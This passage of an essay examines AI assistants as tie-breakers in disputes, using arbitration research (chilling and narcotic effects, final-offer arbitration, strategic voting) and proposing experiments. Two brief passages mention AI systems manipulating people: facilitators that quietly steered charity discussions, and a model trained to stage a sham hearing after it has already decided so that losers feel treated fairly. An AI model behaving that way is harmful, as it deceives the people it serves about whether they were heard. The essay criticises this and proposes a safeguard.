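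The researchers should ask the losing side to rate how fair the decision was, but how the losers behave matters more. The researchers could offer them a new hearing for a small fee and count how many paid. They could also give losers an easy way to avoid carrying out the decision, see whether they used it, and check after a month whether the group was still working together. In a second deadlock, the researchers could ask both sides whether they wanted the same tie-breaker again, before anyone knew the result.

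Half the losers, chosen at random, should also learn how the tie-breaker reached its decision, including how often the AI model gave a different answer when asked again. If they accepted the result much less readily than the other half did, the higher ratings in that half would have depended on not knowing how the decision was made. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 400 losers in each group being compared. They would have to recruit many more than that because they would exclude cases in which the tie-breakers disagreed.

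### Acceptance and the right to decide

Even a perfect result in such an experiment would show only that people saw the decision as legitimate. The participants in Fulay and colleagues' study came to trust decisions they had no obligation to accept, since the votes were fictitious. People in the charity discussions liked having AI facilitators, even though the facilitators were quietly steering the discussions.

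On the consent view, a ruling binds Piet only if he agreed beforehand to obey it, however he reacts to the result. If his reaction decided whether the ruling was rightful, a stubborn partner could escape every decision by refusing to accept it, and an easygoing one would be bound by anything. Piet could still choose to adopt a ruling he had never agreed to obey, but it would then bind him because of his new agreement, not because the assistant had any authority when it ruled.

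This matters more with AI because developers can train a model to make losing feel better. After it had already chosen, a model could thank Piet for explaining about the kitchen, repeat his best argument in his own words and invite him to add anything he liked. He would probably feel the decision was fairer, since people rate decisions that way even when they speak too late to affect them, but he would not have had a real hearing. A simple safeguard is for the assistant to take both partners' statements before it forms a view, and to let them correct its summary of what they said.

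Acceptance still matters in practice because somebody has to carry out the decision. Tyler found that people who regarded the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, although such reports aren't always truthful. Lee and colleagues cite research that links fair procedures to better adherence to negotiated agreements. Chugunova and Luhan describe a field experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, where some workers got their lists of items to collect from a computer and others from a human manager. Those assigned by the computer thought the assignment fairer and worked almost 20 per cent more efficiently. The experiment involved routine work rather than a dispute, but it is better evidence of how people behave than a questionnaire.

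Rosa and Piet depend on this kind of goodwill more than most people in a lawsuit do. A court could perhaps hold Piet to the lease, but it cannot make him get up at four in the morning and care about the bread. So if two tie-breakers have an equal right to decide, the partners have a good reason to pick the one whose decisions the loser will find easier to accept. If only one has that right, the other's popularity does not make up for lacking it.

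## How a ready tie-breaker changes bargaining

If Rosa and Piet both accept a tie-breaker, they will know while they argue that it will also be there for later disagreements. If they can always ask for a ruling, neither has to make the awkward offer that might have settled the matter. The partners could get worse at settling things themselves even if every ruling is fair.

Labour relations experts raised this worry in the 1960s, when American states were deciding how to settle the pay of public employees who were not allowed to strike. One of the two effects they named, the chilling effect, is that the parties hold back concessions because they expect the arbitrator to split the difference. Suppose Rosa wants 400 euros a month to accept Station Road and Piet offers 100. An assistant that splits the difference will award 250. If Rosa first comes down to 300, it will award 200. Each euro she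 concedes costs her fifty cents, so she does better to stay at 400 or ask for 500.

The narcotic effect is that parties who have used an arbitrator come to depend on one. The US labour secretary Willard Wirtz warned in 1963 that arbitration offered an "easy and habit forming release" from hard bargaining. Unlike chilling, this habit can form even when the arbitrator's award doesn't move with the parties' demands. It requires only that the arbitrator be easy to reach, as an assistant on both partners' phones is.

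### Police and firefighters in New York

New York has the longest record. Its Taylor Law of 1967 gave public employees mediation and fact-finding, in which a neutral person recommends nonbinding terms. From 1974, police and firefighters who could not agree with their city went to binding arbitration. *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2009) compared the first three years of arbitration with a later period.

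| | 1974–76 | 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter negotiations that deadlocked | 57% | 28% |
| Police negotiations that deadlocked | 74% | 40% |
| Firefighter contracts settled by an award | 26% | 7% |
| Police contracts settled by an award | 31% | 9% |

Reliance on arbitration thus fell over time. The later percentages are estimates, because nobody had counted how many contracts came up for negotiation each year, and a flood destroyed some of the records from the years in between. The process had also become much slower, which may have discouraged people from using it. Some cities still used arbitration heavily, such as Buffalo, which needed it for nearly every police and firefighter contract after 1995. Kochan and colleagues saw a link between heavy use and a city's money troubles.

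The early years look worse. Between 1968 and 1975, the share of police and firefighter negotiations that deadlocked rose from 41 per cent in the first round to 65 per cent in the fifth. Most of those rounds took place before awards became binding, so even a tie-breaker that only gives advice might make deadlocks more likely. In *Estimating the Narcotic Effect of Public Sector Impasse Procedures* (1981), Butler and Ehrenberg reanalysed the data and concluded that past use of the procedures did make further use more likely at first, but that the effect later reversed. Thomas Kochan and Jean Baderschneider, who had collected the data, replied that the reversal came partly from leaving out the cities that always or never deadlocked.

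The two pairs of researchers were arguing about a real difficulty. It is hard to tell whether a city that goes to arbitration five times in a row has formed a habit or has some other reason, such as a quarrelsome mayor. In *Is Arbitration Addictive?*, Currie and Farber tried to isolate the effect of having used arbitration before. They found no such effect in a laboratory experiment and only weak evidence of one among teachers in British Columbia.

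Arbitration seems to have affected pay very little. Between 2001 and 2006, arbitrators' awards and voluntary settlements gave New York police nearly identical rises, of 3.3 to 3.6 per cent. Kochan and colleagues attribute this to arbitrators copying other settlements, as the law requires. Awards could also influence settlements, since a union that can predict the award has little reason to settle for less. If so, an assistant that favoured the highest total satisfaction would influence many agreements reached without it.

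### More disputes, smaller losses

Laboratory experiments show a clearer effect. In *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* (Bolton and Katok, 1998), students bargained twelve times with the same partner over how to divide 100 chips worth 24 cents each. In 25 pairs, both students got nothing if they failed to agree. In another 25, a computer arbitrator gave each student 45 chips on average in that case.

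Disputes fell from 18 per cent in the first six rounds to 7 per cent in the last six without an arbitrator, and from 37 to 22 per cent with one. Both groups learned to agree more often, but the group with an arbitrator started from a higher dispute rate and seems to have learned more slowly. Bolton and Katok propose this slower learning as a better definition of the narcotic effect. Their evidence for slower learning is moderate, because the result fell just short of significance under one of their three statistical methods.

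The same figures are also a good reason to have a tie-breaker. When a round failed, pairs without an arbitrator lost all 100 chips, while pairs with one lost only about 10. In the last six rounds, pairs without an arbitrator therefore lost about 7 chips a round on average, and pairs with one lost about 2, even though they agreed less often. If Rosa and Piet would otherwise lose both leases on Friday, a few extra rulings may be worth accepting.

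Unlike chips, the terms of a real agreement differ from one another. Bolton and Katok point out that an arbitrator may struggle to find out what each side values, because both have reasons to hide it. An assistant that only picks a lease would miss a trade such as agreeing to Station Road in return for Rosa's later start and taxi rides.

Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, objected that experiments like this one could not test the original chilling effect. The computer drew its awards at random, regardless of the parties' offers, so nobody could influence it by holding out. Kritikos used graduate students as arbitrators instead. Fifty pairs bargained under each arrangement, and the sum they were dividing shrank the longer they took. Without arbitration, 8 per cent of negotiations ended in dispute, compared with 34 per cent when the arbitrator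 could award anything.

In twelve disputes in that second group, one bargainer was tougher than the other, judged by their opening demands. The arbitrators gave the tougher one more than half in eleven of them, with an average of 58 per cent before costs. Holding out therefore won bargainers a larger share, at least when the arbitrators were untrained students. Professional arbitrators may be harder to sway, since Bolton and Katok cite substantial evidence that they do not simply split the difference. Their awards can fall midway between the two demands just because each side has set its demand at a similar distance from the award it expects.

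Rosa and Piet could find out which kind of arbitrator their assistant resembles by giving it the same file several times, changing only Rosa's demand from 400 to 600 euros, and seeing whether the award rises. If it does, both partners have a reason to stop making concessions.

### When the arbitrator must pick one offer

In 1966, the economist Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration as a remedy for chilling. Each side submits an offer, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two without changing it. A side that makes an extreme demand therefore risks having the arbitrator choose the other side's offer. American baseball has used the method for salaries since the 1970s, and a US law has applied it to some disputes over medical bills since 2022.

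Stevens hoped that the two offers would approach each other until the parties settled. Henry Farber in 1980, and Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill in 1983, worked out how far apart the offers should remain. Suppose Piet offers a and Rosa asks for b. Neither knows what figure the arbitrator will think fair, but they agree on how likely each figure is. Call the density of this distribution f and its median m. The arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer to the fair figure, so Piet wins if that figure is below the midpoint, (a + b)/2.

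If Rosa asks for one euro more, she gains a euro whenever she wins. With a symmetric distribution, such as the normal, she wins half the time, so she gains half a euro on average. But the midpoint also moves up by half a euro, which lowers her chance of winning by about f(m)/2. When that shift makes her lose, she is b − a worse off. The gain and loss balance when b − a = 1/f(m). Piet's calculation mirrors hers, so each offer is 1/(2f(m)) from the median. For a normal distribution, the gap between the offers is √(2π), or about 2.5, standard deviations.

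*A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* (Dickinson, 2004) tested this with 48 pairs of students. The figure the arbitrator considered fair averaged 500 with a standard deviation of 60, so the formula predicts offers of 425 and 575, which are 2.5 standard deviations apart. The students' offers were about that far apart. But they were about as far apart under a hybrid procedure that should in theory have brought them together at 500, so the match may be partly luck.

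Every form of arbitration raised the number of disputes among Dickinson's students, and final-offer arbitration did no better than the ordinary kind. Dickinson suspects that the cause was optimism about the ruling. In related experiments, both sides saw a list of the arbitrator's past decisions, yet those who wanted a low figure expected a ruling of 466 on average, and those who wanted a high one expected 524. Publishing an assistant's past decisions might therefore do less than hoped to make Rosa and Piet expect the same ruling.

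Kritikos got a more encouraging result, with disputes in 14 per cent of negotiations under final-offer arbitration and 34 per cent under ordinary arbitration. This makes sense if the main effect of final offers is to remove the reward for influencing an arbitrator who splits the difference. Dickinson's arbitrator was a computer that the bargainers could not influence, so final offers had no such reward to remove.

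Whether parties talk before or after submitting their offers also affects how often they settle. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024), students negotiated 1,530 times in a game where one side knew more about the case than the other. Under ordinary arbitration, 41 per cent of negotiations ended in a dispute. Under final-offer arbitration, 56 per cent did when the parties talked before submitting their offers, but 37 per cent did when they submitted their offers first. Under the American Arbitration Association's default rules, the parties also submit first, exchanging offers two weeks before the hearing.

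When the only choice is between two leases, the decision already works like final-offer arbitration, because there is no middle option. Final-offer arbitration becomes useful when each partner can submit a package of terms, such as Station Road with a monthly payment and a later start for Rosa.

### An assistant everyone can predict

If the formula holds, the partners' offers should move closer together as an AI system's rulings become easier to predict. Suppose the partners expect the assistant to consider about 250 euros fair, with a standard deviation of 40. Their offers should be about 200 and 300. With a standard deviation of 4, they should be about 245 and 255, and with no uncertainty both should be 250. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding about AI systems, and it assumes that both partners have the same expectation and care only about the average result.

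Predictability could also lead Rosa and Piet to ask for rulings more often. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, found fewer disputes when an ordinary arbitrator's awards were harder to predict, presumably because cautious people settled to avoid the risk. Rosa and Piet might be 10 euros apart and still ask the assistant, since neither has much to fear from its ruling. That would do little harm over such a small sum. The bigger harm is that they would be trying to guess what the assistant considers fair instead of learning what the other needs.

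The inference also depends on both partners being equally well informed. If Rosa has tried the case privately, as a company can with the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator, she may know that the answer is 250 while Piet still thinks it uncertain. If Piet then offers 200, Rosa can ask for 299 and win, because 299 is one euro closer to 250 than his offer. Current models are not fully predictable, though. In Du's tests, they sometimes changed their answer to an identical request.

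### Exaggerated ratings

A fixed formula stops rewarding stubbornness, but it gives people a reason to exaggerate. Rosa and Piet's honest ratings of the three shops give Mill Street the highest total. Piet can change the result by claiming to care only about Station Road, and Rosa can exaggerate in response.

| Ratings (Rosa, Piet) | Mill Street | Canal Street | Station Road | Sum rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
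| Both honest | 10, 2 | 7, 4 | 5, 5 | Mill Street, 12 |
| Piet exaggerates | 10, 0 | 7, 0 | 5, 10 | Station Road, 15 |
| Both exaggerate | 10, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 10 | Tie at 10 |

The ratings in the last row contain no more information than the original votes. Canal Street, the compromise, now has no points and can no longer win. Switching to the Nash product rule or the worst-off rule would not help, because the product and the lower rating are now zero for every shop, so both rules give a three-way tie.

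Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem is very general. Suppose a voting rule always picks one winner from the voters' rankings, and at least three options can win. If no voter can ever do better by misreporting their ranking, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win. Gibbard's version also covers procedures that use something other than rankings, so replacing the formula with an assistant that reads letters does not avoid the problem. If the assistant's choice depends only on what the partners tell it, then in some situations the best thing for one partner to write will depend on what the other has written.

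The theorem does not apply when there are only two options. With two leases, neither partner can gain by voting for the one they dislike. It also does not apply to lotteries, and random dictatorship gives nobody a reason to lie. It does not show that people will often manipulate a rule successfully, since a partner may not know enough about the other's ratings to try. An assistant can also check some claims, for example by comparing the measurements if Piet insists that the Mill Street kitchen is too small for his ovens.

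The theorem also assumes that people may rank the options in any order, but some questions are simpler. Suppose the partners are choosing an opening time, and each has a favourite and likes other times less the further they are from it. They can agree in advance on a default of seven o'clock and then take the middle time among Rosa's, Piet's and the default. If she wants six and he wants eight, they open at seven, and he gains nothing by claiming to want ten. This does not work for Rosa's monthly payment, because she always wants more and Piet always wants to pay less, so the middle amount would always be the default.

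### When a majority can exaggerate too

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a further risk that larger groups face. In the Moral Machine project, millions of people said whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other researchers had proposed describing each person's answers by a list of weights, such as how much age should count, and having the car follow the average of these lists.

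Feffer and colleagues modelled a population with a majority and a minority, in which everyone within a group has the same preferences. They treated each list of weights as an arrow and measured disagreement by the angle between the two groups' arrows. In this model, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, even when everyone is honest. A minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of the disputed cases if the arrows are at right angles, and only about 13 per cent if they are 150 degrees apart.

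Strategic reporting makes this much worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average exactly match its own true preferences. The majority therefore wins all the disputed cases in every pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning a pair of definite reports that neither group wants to change. No such equilibrium exists when the groups are close in size and nearly opposed, because each group then always has a reason to revise its report in response to the other's.

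The model assumes a minority, so it does not cover Rosa and Piet or a committee split exactly in half. It also averages weights, which differs from adding up ratings of shops. But it would apply to an association that trained an assistant on its members' averaged preferences to break future ties. A faction with 55 per cent of the members might then control decisions on which the committee was evenly split. Using the median instead of the average would not protect the minority, because in this model the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

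### Making it less ready

The simplest remedy is a fee. Ashenfelter and colleagues found that disputes became rarer as they became more expensive. A human arbitrator's bill and the weeks of waiting unintentionally discourage people from seeking a ruling, and a free assistant removes both. But a fee hurts Piet, who has no savings, more than Rosa, so she could use the threat of a ruling against him. The partners might do better to give up something they have in equal supply, such as time, by each working an extra early shift.

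A delay requires nothing from the parties and gives them time to make another offer. New York's arbitration awards became rarer as the process became slower, though the figures do not show that the slowdown caused the decline. But waiting favours the status quo, as Speaker Denison's rule does, and it does not help partners who have a deadline on Friday.

The partners could instead limit themselves to three rulings a year, which would encourage them to save the assistant for important questions. But once they have used all three, the more stubborn partner has the advantage again. A partner who expected to lose a ruling on the lease could also use up the rulings by refusing to agree on minor matters, such as which napkins to buy.

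Reporting privately to the assistant keeps Rosa's true minimum from Piet, but she still has a reason to inflate the figure if the assistant may later set the payment, as she would with a human mediator who may later decide. Changing the incentives may not be enough to make people honest. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes earlier experiments in which a large enough bonus for settling made telling the truth each bargainer's best strategy. The bonus improved results, but people still shaded their figures.

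Final offers followed by more talks seem the most promising of these. Each partner would submit a complete package and see the other's, and they would have a day or two to agree before the assistant picked one. This includes a short delay, removes the reward for extreme demands and leaves room for trades the assistant would not have thought of. The support for it comes mostly from experiments in which students divided small sums, and Dickinson's results suggest that final offers alone may not help.

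### Records that would decide the matter

An app that many flatmates or small businesses use to run their shared affairs could supply much better evidence. Its developer could randomly choose which groups get an AI tie-breaker at once and which get it only after a year. Researchers would need to count all disagreements, including those people settled without help, because the lack of a count of negotiations weakens the New York figures. They should also record each side's successive offers. If chilling occurs, people in groups with the tie-breaker will start further apart and concede less, even in disputes they eventually settle themselves.

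To test for reliance, the developer could recruit groups that agree to an experiment. When they reached their first deadlock, half would be randomly assigned to the tie-breaker and the rest to another round of mediation. All groups would have the same options at their second deadlock. If the groups that had already received a ruling asked for a ruling more often than the others, the first ruling would be the cause, since random assignment would make quarrelsome groups equally common in both halves. The developer could also vary the fee, the delay and whether the AI system sees the parties' offers before it decides.

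In Bolton and Katok's experiment, the pairs with an arbitrator had more disputes but lost less, so a higher number of rulings would not by itself show that the tie-breaker does harm. The researchers would also have to compare how much time and money each group lost, whether its agreements included trades like Rosa's taxi, and whether its members were still together two years later. They could then switch the tie-breaker off for a few months. If the groups that had used it settled fewer disagreements than groups that had never had one, they would have lost some of their ability to agree.
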